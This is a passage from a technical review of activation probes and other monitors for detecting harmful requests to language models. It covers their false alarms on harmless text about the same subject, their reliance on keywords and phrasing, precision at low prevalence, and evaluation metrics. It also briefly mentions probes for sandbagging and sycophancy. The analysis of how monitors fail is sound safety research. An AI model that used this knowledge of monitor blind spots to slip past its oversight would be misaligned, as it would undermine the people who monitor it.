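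Averaging scores over a text can lose most of a signal that appears in only a few tokens. As a simplified example, suppose a text has 400 tokens whose scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and nervousness raises the score of just one token by 4. Averaging divides the increase by 400 but the noise by only √400 = 20, so *D* falls from 4 for the single token to 0.2 for the text. If nervousness instead raises all 400 scores by 0.2, the average also rises by 0.2, and *D* for the text is 4.

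The highest token score has the opposite strengths. With a threshold of 4, the chance that at least one of 400 ordinary tokens exceeds it is 1.3 percent. Setting the threshold for the average to give the same false positive rate leads to this comparison:

| | One token raised by 4 | All tokens raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall using the average | 2% | 96% |
| Recall using the highest token | 51% | 3% |

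A topic probably resembles the right-hand column, and nervousness that shows in one adjective resembles the left-hand column. If researchers compare broad and narrow concepts using only averages, some of the gap may come from the pooling rule. Hate speech can also depend on a single word, so averaging may have lowered the ratio for Ponde and colleagues' tweets. Averaging does less harm than in the example if later tokens also carry the signal.

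Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold to check how much of the useful evidence lies in the highest scores. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5 to 10 percent of in-concept tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more in-concept tokens but also too many others. Sparse autoencoder features were an exception and performed about equally well over a wide range of thresholds, perhaps because their training already removes most weak activity.

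### Neurons that related concepts share

Overlap can also mean that the same neurons respond to two concepts. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) treats each neuron as a classifier for a concept, using its highest value over a sentence's tokens as the score. A neuron counts as an expert for the concept if its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, is above a threshold. In RoBERTa-large, which has 221,184 neurons, the median concept had seven experts with an average precision of at least 0.95.

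*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten domains, each with a general concept and four members, such as "animal" with cat, dog, cheetah and horse. It uses the Pythia models, which have published snapshots from throughout training. For each domain, it measures what fraction of the experts that the members have in common are also experts for the general concept.

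In the fully trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this share was between 55 and 84 percent in nine of the ten domains, including 61 percent for animals, 72 percent for furniture and 84 percent for vehicles. It was only 15 percent for occupations. When Fedzechkina and colleagues paired general concepts with random or mismatched members, the average share was never much above 10 percent. So in most domains, the neurons that members have in common mainly reflect the category.

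These percentages do not show how many experts "cat" shares with "dog". Fedzechkina and colleagues found more overlap between concepts in the same domain than between unrelated concepts. "Motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared more experts with each other than either did with "vehicle". The overlap between concepts matched human judgments of similarity about as closely as people's judgments match each other.

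Shared neurons do not make two concepts indistinguishable, because a probe can still use the neurons that only one of them activates.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) suggests how small the overlap within a domain can be. It examines a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised modules, also called experts, that each contain many neurons. For each of the 128 modules in one layer, the study identified a characteristic set of sparse autoencoder features. It then compared pairs of sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

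The average overlap was 0.0052 for modules in the same domain, about five times the average of 0.0010 for modules in different domains. At the same-domain average, two sets of equal size would share only about 1 percent of their features. Even among the 20 most similar pairs, which include two modules for JavaScript web programming, the median share was 12 percent.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found even less sharing. For each of several psychological traits, it took the 10 percent of neurons most selective for that trait. Two random sets of this size would share 1 percent of all neurons, but the sets for every pair of traits shared far fewer. The method may explain part of this low overlap. It measures selectivity for each trait against all the others, so a neuron that responds to two traits looks less selective for both.

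In Suau and colleagues' data, the choice of negative sentences can greatly affect how well a neuron detects a concept. For 1,344 of their concepts, the positive sentences contain a word in one particular meaning and the negative sentences do not contain the word. For another 297, the negative sentences contain the same word in a different meaning, such as a musical note instead of a written one. In RoBERTa-large, the best neuron had an average precision above 0.90 for almost all concepts in the first group, but many concepts in the second group had no neuron that detected them well.

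The two meanings of "note" are not especially close, so the difficulty comes more from the shared word than from a fine distinction in meaning. A neuron that responds to "note" in any sense would separate sentences with the word from sentences without it very well, but would tell the two meanings apart no better than chance. Consistent with this, the early layers contained many neurons that could make the first distinction and few that could make the second. A probe that combines many neurons might still tell the meanings apart.

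## False alarms of safety monitors on harmless text about the same subject

A probe meant to detect harmful requests must separate them from harmless requests on the same subject, a fine-grained distinction like the one between two senses of "note". Words such as "exploit" and "pathogen" appear in requests from both attackers and the people who defend against them, so they distinguish these requests from ordinary traffic but not from each other. Each false alarm may block someone with a legitimate question.

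### Attackers and defenders ask similar questions

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattack requests closely resemble defensive security requests, which are common and valuable, and to a lesser extent resemble programming requests, which are even more common.

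*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overlap between harmless and harmful requests to activities such as scanning a network, which is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. Two requests to scan a network can therefore have the same technical content and opposite labels. In contrast, developing a patch is always harmless and stealing credentials is always harmful.

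Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 33,132 ordinary coding prompts and on two sets of "hard negatives", harmless security requests that resemble attacks. Security experts compiled the first set, which includes questions about how a past breach worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training platforms. The second set contains synthetic conversations that seem to be turning malicious but never do. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of 1/149 for the first set and 1/61 for the second, so the sets probably contain only 149 and 61 examples. At that size, one more false alarm on the second set raises its error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

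The table shows the share of each set that a detector flags. An attention probe averages token scores with learned weights, and MultiMax adds up the highest token scores along several learned directions.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Hard negatives, single prompts | Hard negatives, conversations | Short attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 86.3% |
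| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 88.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 90.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 84.7% |
| Probe design found by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 84.0% |

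Every detector flags single-prompt hard negatives roughly 10 to 50 times as often as ordinary coding prompts. We would expect this from probes with a fixed threshold if they detect fine-grained distinctions less well than broad ones, but the problem isn't limited to probes. The prompted models, which read the text and answer in words, show the same pattern. Flash catches as many of the short attack prompts as the windowed attention probe but flags twice as many of the single-prompt hard negatives.

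The false alarm rate also depends on the pooling rule. The probe that scores each conversation by its highest moving average flags three-quarters of the harmless ones, perhaps because one suspicious passage is enough to trigger it and a long conversation about security is likely to contain one.

These rates depend partly on how the developers weighted different errors when they chose thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a hard negative, and the data they used to choose the thresholds contained no hard negatives. When they gave missed attacks less weight, the share of single-prompt hard negatives that the windowed attention probe flagged fell from 6.7 to 2.0 percent, but the share of short attack prompts it caught also fell, from 91.4 to 83.3 percent.

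The separation *D* removes most of this effect. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, the windowed attention probe has a *D* of 2.9 between attacks and single-prompt hard negatives at the first threshold and 3.0 at the second. *D* is 3.8 between attacks and ordinary coding prompts at both thresholds. The fine distinction is therefore harder for this probe, but the probe still separates attacks from hard negatives well. The probes' training data included some hard negatives, which may have helped.

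Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a prompted model. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the model. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The lowest error came from sending about 8 percent of prompts to the model, though the error bars are wide.

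That result is weak evidence about the fine distinction. Hard negatives have little weight in the overall error, and Flash alone makes more mistakes on them than the probe does. Adding Flash may have helped mainly with other kinds of prompts.

### Terms that experts share with attackers

In biology and chemistry, harmless expert discussion often contains the same terms as requests for help with weapons. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) argues that many probes react to these terms because a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. The paper notes that earlier probes had this problem even though they were trained on plenty of harmless text from the field.

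Their method starts with a linear probe that scores every token, then averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. An earlier method, SWiM, gives each window a weight in training that grows exponentially with its score. A window that scores 6 counts e³ ≈ 20 times as much as one that scores 3, so the probe learns mostly from its most extreme windows. He and colleagues instead score a text in training by the plain average of its *K* highest windows, with *K* = 8:

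text score = (sum of the 8 highest window scores) / 8

The eight highest-scoring windows in a harmless text might score 6, 4, 1, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −2, while those in a harmful text all score 3. The harmless text then scores higher than the harmful one if the monitor uses only the top window (6 against 3), but lower if it averages all eight (about 0.6 against 3).

They also add a penalty to the loss for harmless texts:

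loss = classification loss + 0.01 × (variance of the window scores)

The variance gives more weight to windows with high scores, so the penalty discourages isolated spikes. Harmful texts are exempt because the evidence of harm may be in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to harmful texts too, detection got slightly worse.

The average of the eight highest windows can be high without evidence from different parts of a text. Each window starts one token after the last, so a single token belongs to 16 windows, and one extreme term could in principle account for all eight.

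The method still raised recall substantially on the biology test sets. He and colleagues report a gain of 35.55 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. They probably mean percentage points, because the 16.80 percent gain they report beside it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. In the same comparison, AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal spread, that rise would take recall from about 66 to 74 percent. The much larger reported gain suggests that the older probe gave a few harmless texts extremely high scores. Such scores hardly affect AUROC, but they raise the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1 percent.

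Their chemistry tests come close to isolating the effect of the harmless text's subject, because the harmful examples stay the same while the harmless ones change. The table gives log-space AUROC for probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This measure covers only false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent and gives the lower rates more weight. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores about 2.

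| Harmless examples | Average over tokens | SWiM | Average of 8 windows, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chats on other subjects | 55.7 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| User chats about chemistry | 30.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 46.6 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| School and college science exams | 74.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The first two rows come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Switching from other subjects to chemistry lowers the score by at least about 20 points for all three probes. The improved probe's score also drops, by 17 points on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-9B.

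The exam questions are about chemistry, biology and physics, yet the two window-based probes separate them from harmful requests almost perfectly, and better than they separate chats on other subjects from those requests. This may be because an exam question looks different from a request for help. Sharing a subject seems to cause false alarms mainly when the harmless text also has the form of a harmful request.

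He et al. also tested the probes on harmless requests containing alarming terms. They took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a model work them into crossword clues, typo corrections, questions about word origins and similar requests. A second model removed anything remotely suspicious, leaving 448 prompts. All the probes had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. So did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, even though fine-tuning could adapt its internal processing to the task. The improved probe still wrongly flagged some questions about how to progress in a game that simulates a pandemic. It also did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the suspicious evidence is spread over many windows, so averaging can't remove it.

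### Harmless text with suspicious wording

Removing training examples that rely on obvious words does not fully solve the problem either. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes situations, in which a wrong answer from the model could cause real harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. To remove those that relied too heavily on words such as "emergency" and "trivial", the researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone and dropped the examples it was most confident about. Their probe still classed "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

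Across six test sets, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a 1 percent false positive rate. The same 70-billion-parameter model caught about 55 percent when prompted to judge the text.

Disputed labels may account for part of this. The human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's test labels 86.7 percent of the time and with one another 77.6 percent of the time. At a strict threshold, a few wrong labels can greatly reduce measured recall. Suppose 3 percent of the texts labelled negative are really high-stakes, and a perfect probe scores them just like the texts labelled positive. If only 1 percent of the labelled negatives may exceed the threshold, it must be high enough that only a third of the mislabelled texts exceed it. Only a third of the labelled positives then exceed it too, so measured recall is 33 percent, although AUROC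 is still 0.985.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined more directly what a probe learns from a broad contrast. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, mostly using the final token's activation at the last layer. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, with most accuracies above 95 percent. Probes on three models reached 94 to 98 percent even at the first layer, where the final token's activation contains little information about the rest of the text. A trivial difference, such as whether texts end in a question mark, may therefore have been enough.

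Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the harmful requests by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and several datasets, the probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions. For two of the harmful datasets, GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions without changing their meaning, and the probes then flagged at most 17 percent. Much of the false alarm rate must therefore have come from the way harmful requests are phrased, not from their subject.

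Some of the harmless twins are odd sentences, which makes them a slightly unfair test. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". But the probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of ordinary questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds that standard activation probes are weak at separating harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. It describes these probes as sophisticated keyword counters. It also finds that probes can miss harmful text that differs from their training examples.

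### Pairs that share a subject

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compared requests that share both a subject and a general form. Language models wrote 450 pairs, each with one request for a harmful action and one for legitimate work, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

The probes used the difference between mean activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 ordinary instructions, in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz set each threshold so that the probe caught about 95 percent of another 100 harmful requests, then left both unchanged. The results below are for the main set of 70 pairs.

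| | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| *D*, if scores are bell-shaped with equal spread | 3.8–4.4 | 0.7–1.5 |
| Harmful requests flagged | – | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | – | 69–99% |

The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. This is close to the result in the invented two-axis example, where a probe trained against off-topic negatives flagged 91 percent of same-topic negatives.

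The scores still contained some information about harm, since the harmful request in a pair scored higher 83 to 93 percent of the time. A monitor can't make this comparison, because it scores one request at a time and applies the same threshold to all subjects. If a harmful and a harmless request about malware score 8 and 7, and a pair about locks scores 5 and 4, the harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23 to 33 percent.

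The same probes rarely flagged XSTest prompts, unlike the probes of Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different layers, pooling rules and training methods, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A probe could pass XSTest just by recognising the subject, because a question about killing a Python process shares only a word with the subject of violence. The same probe could still fail on the matched pairs, where both requests are about malware.

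Schwarz also trained logistic regression and two kinds of non-linear probe on the same broad data. These probes raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful requests. Classifiers that used only the words of the text also did worse on the pairs than on the broad test. A more flexible probe evidently doesn't help much if it is never trained to separate two requests on the same subject.

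### A missing distinction or an easier cue

These false alarms could arise because the model does not represent harmful intent separately from the subject, or because the probe learned an easier cue that worked just as well on its training data.

Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a text was harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the texts came from the original collections, where a classifier that only counts words can also separate harmful from harmless. They do not report how the models judged the harmless counterparts of the harmful texts.

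A plot of the activations along the directions of greatest variance showed harmful requests clustered together with their similarly worded harmless counterparts. This is good evidence that phrasing strongly affects activations, but only weak evidence that intent has no effect, because such a plot can miss a difference that lies in a direction with little variance, as the language-identification probes of Holmström and colleagues showed.

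Retraining the probes is a better test. In the three models where Schwarz trained probes on labelled matched pairs, the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the activations of at least those models contain something that separates the two. This supports the explanation that the original probes relied on an easier cue. However, language models wrote the pairs, and if the harmless requests often mention authorisation, for instance, a retrained probe may have learned that word instead of anything about intent.

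McKenzie and colleagues also raised their probes' average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, and to above 0.97 with 256. The activations had not changed, so the original training data must have caused part of the shortfall, although the new examples could also have taught the probes cues specific to each dataset.

A probe's score also depends on which activations it reads. Most probes read the running vector that each layer adds to. In the chemistry tests, He and colleagues got log-space AUROC scores 7 to 12 points higher by reading the output of each layer's second step before it is added to that vector. An ordinary probe may therefore score low only because it reads the wrong activations.

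Probes for a model's own behaviour also seem to rely on easy cues. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions or written reasoning. This drop shows that the probes used that text, but we would also expect it if the model had no other representation of the behaviour.

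The best evidence that models represent the distinction weakly is that larger classifiers make similar mistakes. Prompted Flash and the fine-tuned classifier of He and colleagues can use the model's full processing, yet both still have trouble with harmless text that resembles harmful text. However, Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on Flash's activations, and most of those probes flagged fewer of the hard negatives than Flash did when prompted. The activations evidently contain information that Flash's answers do not reflect, so a model's wrong answer does not prove that its activations lack the distinction.

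With enough data, a probe can detect harmful text much better than a prompted language model. Alfano and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, using more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. At a threshold that flags at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model prompted to read the text. This suggests that models represent harmful intent to a substantial degree. But some of the harmful pieces involve techniques that are harmful whatever the purpose, so the overall figure doesn't show how well the probe handles techniques such as network scanning, whose harm depends on the purpose.

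The labelling procedure also leaves out the most ambiguous cases. Alfano and colleagues had a model answer a series of policy questions about each piece, and they labelled the piece only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. In real traffic, the monitor has to score those ambiguous cases too.

Neither explanation applies to some of these false alarms, because the text does not show whether the request is harmful. Schwarz points out that this depends on the request's wording, the writer's intent and the circumstances, including whether the writer has permission. An employee testing a company's network and an intruder could type the same sentence. If the earlier context is also the same, the model computes identical activations for both, and no probe can flag one without flagging the other. None of these studies measured how common such cases are. Researchers could estimate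 this by having several security experts independently label the same prompts and counting how often they say the text alone is not enough to decide.

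## Rare concepts and the arithmetic of precision

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it flags very few harmless texts. The share that are wrong depends on how common the concept is, and a concept within a category is never more common than the category itself.

### From error rates to precision

Take *N* texts and let a share π of them contain the concept. A probe with recall *R* correctly flags *R*π*N* of them. If its false positive rate is *F*, it also flags *F*(1 − π)*N* texts that lack the concept. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels:

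precision = *R*π / (*R*π + *F*(1 − π))

Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives a shorter form:

correct flags per false alarm = (*R*/*F*) × (π/(1 − π))

If a rare concept becomes ten times rarer, each false alarm comes with about a tenth as many correct flags. The detector with the larger *R*/*F* still has the higher precision, whatever the prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of language models as citation checkers, reports that if 2 percent of citations were faulty, only 4 percent of the ones GPT-5.1 flagged would be faulty. By the formula, GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a faulty citation as a sound one.

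Nervous comments are only part of the fear family, so they are rarer than the family as a whole. With equal recall and equal false positive rates, a nervousness probe therefore has lower precision than a probe for the whole family, whatever the activations contain. Among the comments that Iyer and colleagues used, 35 percent are neutral and 0.23 percent are nervous. If the probes for these two labels both had a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, precision would be 0.90 for neutral and 0.04 for nervousness, and the F1 scores would be 0.85 and 0.07.

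### A topic probe and a concept probe on the same messages

In a hypothetical stream of 100,000 messages, 10,000 are about biology, and 100 of those are harmful requests. The other 9,900 biology messages are harmless, and the remaining 90,000 messages are on other topics. A topic probe for biology has 95 percent recall and a 0.5 percent false positive rate. A concept probe for the harmful biology requests catches 90 percent of them and flags 5 percent of the harmless biology messages and 0.01 percent of the messages on other topics.

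| | Topic probe | Concept probe |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it should flag | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 90 |
| False alarms on biology | – | 495 |
| False alarms on other topics | 450 | 9 |
| Overall false positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

The two probes have the same overall false positive rate and similar recall, so nearly all of the gap in precision comes from the difference in prevalence. To reach 95 percent precision at the same recall, the concept probe could produce only about four false positives instead of 504.

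Of those 504 false alarms, 98 percent are on biology messages. The overall false alarm rate of 0.5 percent doesn't show this, because nine in ten negatives are about other subjects and the probe almost never flags them.

Filtering by topic first doesn't improve the precision of a probe whose false positives are already nearly all on that topic. If the concept probe were used only on a biology forum, harmful requests would make up 1 percent of its inputs instead of 0.1 percent. But the false positive rate would also rise tenfold, to 5 percent, so precision would still be 15 percent.

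Whether 15 percent precision is too low depends on how the flags are used. Human reviewers would read six or seven flagged messages for each harmful one, which may be acceptable. A system that blocked every flagged message would block about 500 legitimate messages to stop 90 harmful ones.

### Why AUROC and balanced test sets hide the difference

If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, these error rates imply an AUROC of 0.999 for the topic probe and 0.998 for the concept probe. AUROC does not change with prevalence, so it doesn't reflect that there are nine negatives per positive for the topic probe and 999 for the concept probe. Even against same-topic negatives alone, the concept probe's AUROC would be 0.98.

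A balanced test set has a similar effect on precision. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the concept probe's precision would be 99 percent if the negatives came from the whole stream, and 95 percent if they were all about biology.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports measurements of how badly precision carries over from one collection to another. The detector in the study looks for economic announcements by scanning stock futures prices for sudden moves, rather than by probing a model's activations. Its detections can be checked against official calendars.

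| Dates searched | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula gives a precision of 17.7 percent on the third set of dates, whereas averaging the precision on the first two sets would suggest 95.5 percent. The perfect score on meeting dates is uninformative because any detector would have a precision of 100 percent on a set with no negatives.

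The formula works here because one false positive rate fits all the collections. For a concept probe, that rate may change with the mix of negatives, as it does on the biology forum. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect for detectors that look for signs of an attack in an AI agent's record of tool use. These detectors don't read activations, but the arithmetic is the same. One of them, a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879, catches 77 percent of attacks but also flags 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 percent of hard negatives. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7 percent with only ordinary negatives, 7.6 percent with the mix in the test set, and 3.9 percent with only hard negatives. Replacing the mix with only hard negatives lowers precision about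 as much as halving the prevalence would.

Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. For a rare concept, evaluations would be more useful if they reported recall and two false positive rates, one for same-topic negatives and one for off-topic ones. Readers could then calculate the precision to expect on their own traffic.

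### What precision-recall curves add, and where they mislead

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so it shows how many false alarms accompany each level of recall at the test set's prevalence.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision-recall plots for rare classes. In one simulation, a classifier flags half of 1,000 positives and 16 percent of the negatives. With 1,000 negatives, this produces 160 false alarms and a precision of 76 percent. With 10,000 negatives, the same rates produce 1,600 false alarms and a precision of 24 percent. The ROC curve is the same in both cases.

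ROC and precision-recall curves can rank classifiers differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, a type of small regulatory molecule, on 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054, compared with 0.106 for MiRFinder. RNAmicro more often scored a real gene above another candidate, but MiRFinder seems to have done better among the highest-scoring candidates, which a user with limited time would check first.

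Precision-recall areas are hard to compare between concepts because random guessing scores an area equal to the concept's prevalence. An area of 0.106 is about 13 times the guessing score for those genes, but it would be close to the guessing score for a concept present in a tenth of texts. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the guessing score, dividing by it and rescaling the range, but none of these made areas comparable across prevalences. Comparing probes for fear and nervousness by this measure would therefore mix up probe quality with how common each emotion is.

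As an alternative, they suggest calculating AUROC only over low false positive rates, for example up to 10 percent. This partial AUROC focuses on high scores and, like the full AUROC, does not change with prevalence. For a concept present in one text in 1,000, the limit would have to be much lower, since at a false positive rate of 10 percent even perfect recall gives a precision of only 1 percent.

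McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that the precision-recall area is better whenever classes are imbalanced. They show that the measures differ in which mistakes they count most:

AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of *F*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen positive, *F*(*t*) is the false positive rate with the threshold at *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the share of all texts that score above *t*. Because *q*(*t*) is small at high scores, dividing by it gives false positives there more weight.

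For example, if a probe ranks ten texts and the two positives come second and fourth, AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81, and average precision, a standard estimate of the precision-recall area, is 0.50. Correcting the mistake at the top by swapping the first and second texts raises average precision to 0.75, but swapping the third and fourth raises it only to 0.58. Either swap raises AUROC to 0.875.

This emphasis can work against rare concepts when one detector covers several concepts. McDermott and colleagues simulated a population with two groups, one with 5 percent positive cases and the other with 1 percent. At each step they generated 15 small random reorderings of the scores and kept the best one. When they chose by precision-recall area, AUROC rose for the 5 percent group and fell for the 1 percent group. When they chose by AUROC, it rose for both. The effect was mild on four real datasets,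 and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A developer who used precision-recall area to choose a probe for all harmful requests might end up with one that does well on the common kinds and poorly on the rare ones.

McDermott and colleagues recommend comparing models by AUROC when the intended use is unknown, and by the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups is not a concern.

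### Few positives in training

The same probe has lower precision when the concept is rarer in the data it is used on. Rarity in the training data changes the direction the probe learns, because there are fewer positive examples to learn from.

Extra negatives can partly make up for this, as Tyagi and Heimersheim found with spam. Their honesty test had 340 negatives and used answers in which Llama-3.3-70B gave in to pressure and contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average score of the five best probes, compared with balanced training. The last two rows show results for the email spam probes on text messages, which they had not been trained on.

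| | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam, AUROC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Email spam, recall at a 1% false positive rate | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Honesty, AUROC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Honesty, recall at a 1% false positive rate | +0.034 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, AUROC | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| Text-message spam, recall at a 1% false positive rate | −0.031 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives still raised recall for honesty with 50 or more positives, but they lowered it for text messages, perhaps because the probe learned more from them about what ordinary email looks like.

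Half the examples in each test set were positive, so these results do not measure precision in use. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a probe for a concept present in one text in 1,000 would have a precision of at most about 9 percent, even with perfect recall. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes cases where the model has trouble with the distinction, which may be common for narrow concepts.

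Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, varied class balance on a larger scale. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page, and read the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B. They varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent in 19 steps, keeping it the same in training and testing.

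They tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder features would do better under such conditions. They had good reason to expect this, because if a few features capture the concept, the probe has far fewer weights to estimate and sampling error should affect it less. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then compared two procedures. The first used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, and the second could also choose a sparse-feature probe.

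Adding the sparse-feature probes did not meaningfully improve average test AUROC at any class ratio or with as few as two training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues report that the procedure chose these probes more often when the imbalance was extreme, but this did not raise average test AUROC. They got the same overall result with Llama-3.1-8B.

One possible reason is that a dictionary lacks features for narrow concepts, so the probe loses information along with the noise. The experiment did not test this, because it averaged over broad and narrow concepts. Its most extreme ratio, 5 percent, is 50 times the prevalence in the message example. Because the score is AUROC, the experiment shows how imbalance affects probe training but not how many false alarms a probe would raise.

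### Imbalance does most harm when classes overlap

Fine-grained concepts are often both rare and close to their neighbours, and each problem makes the other worse. In *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity*, Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) varied rarity and closeness separately. They drew two classes from bell-shaped distributions in five dimensions, moved them apart in ten steps, and trained networks on 10,000 examples, with 1 to 50 percent from the smaller class. Each test set had equal numbers from both classes.

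Class imbalance greatly reduced performance in the three settings where the classes overlapped most. It had little effect in the fourth setting and none from the fifth on, even when the smaller class made up only 1 percent of examples. Adding layers to the network made almost no difference, except when the classes overlapped completely.

They found a similar pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A network that distinguished dresses from sneakers did about equally well whether the smaller class made up 50 or 2.5 percent of its training data. For shirts and coats, or pullovers and shirts, the same reduction lowered the score by around 70 percent. This comes close to comparing broad and fine-grained distinctions, though it used images and fully trained networks instead of probes.

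Their score is the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls, so it depends on the threshold. A classifier trained to minimize errors sets a high threshold for a rare class. If the classes overlap, the threshold can be so high that the classifier misses most of the rare class, even if it ranks examples as well as it would if the class were common.

A calculation can separate this effect from the shortage of examples. The first two rows below assume that the probe is built from the true class averages and uses the threshold with the fewest errors. The last two rows instead assume that the averages are estimated from 10,000 training examples, and apply the sampling-error formula for a difference-of-means probe with 4,096 numbers per activation and equal noise in every direction.

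| | 50% positives | 2.5% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, *D* = 4 | 98% | 86% |
| Recall, *D* = 2 | 84% | 20% |
| AUROC, *D* = 4 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, *D* = 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

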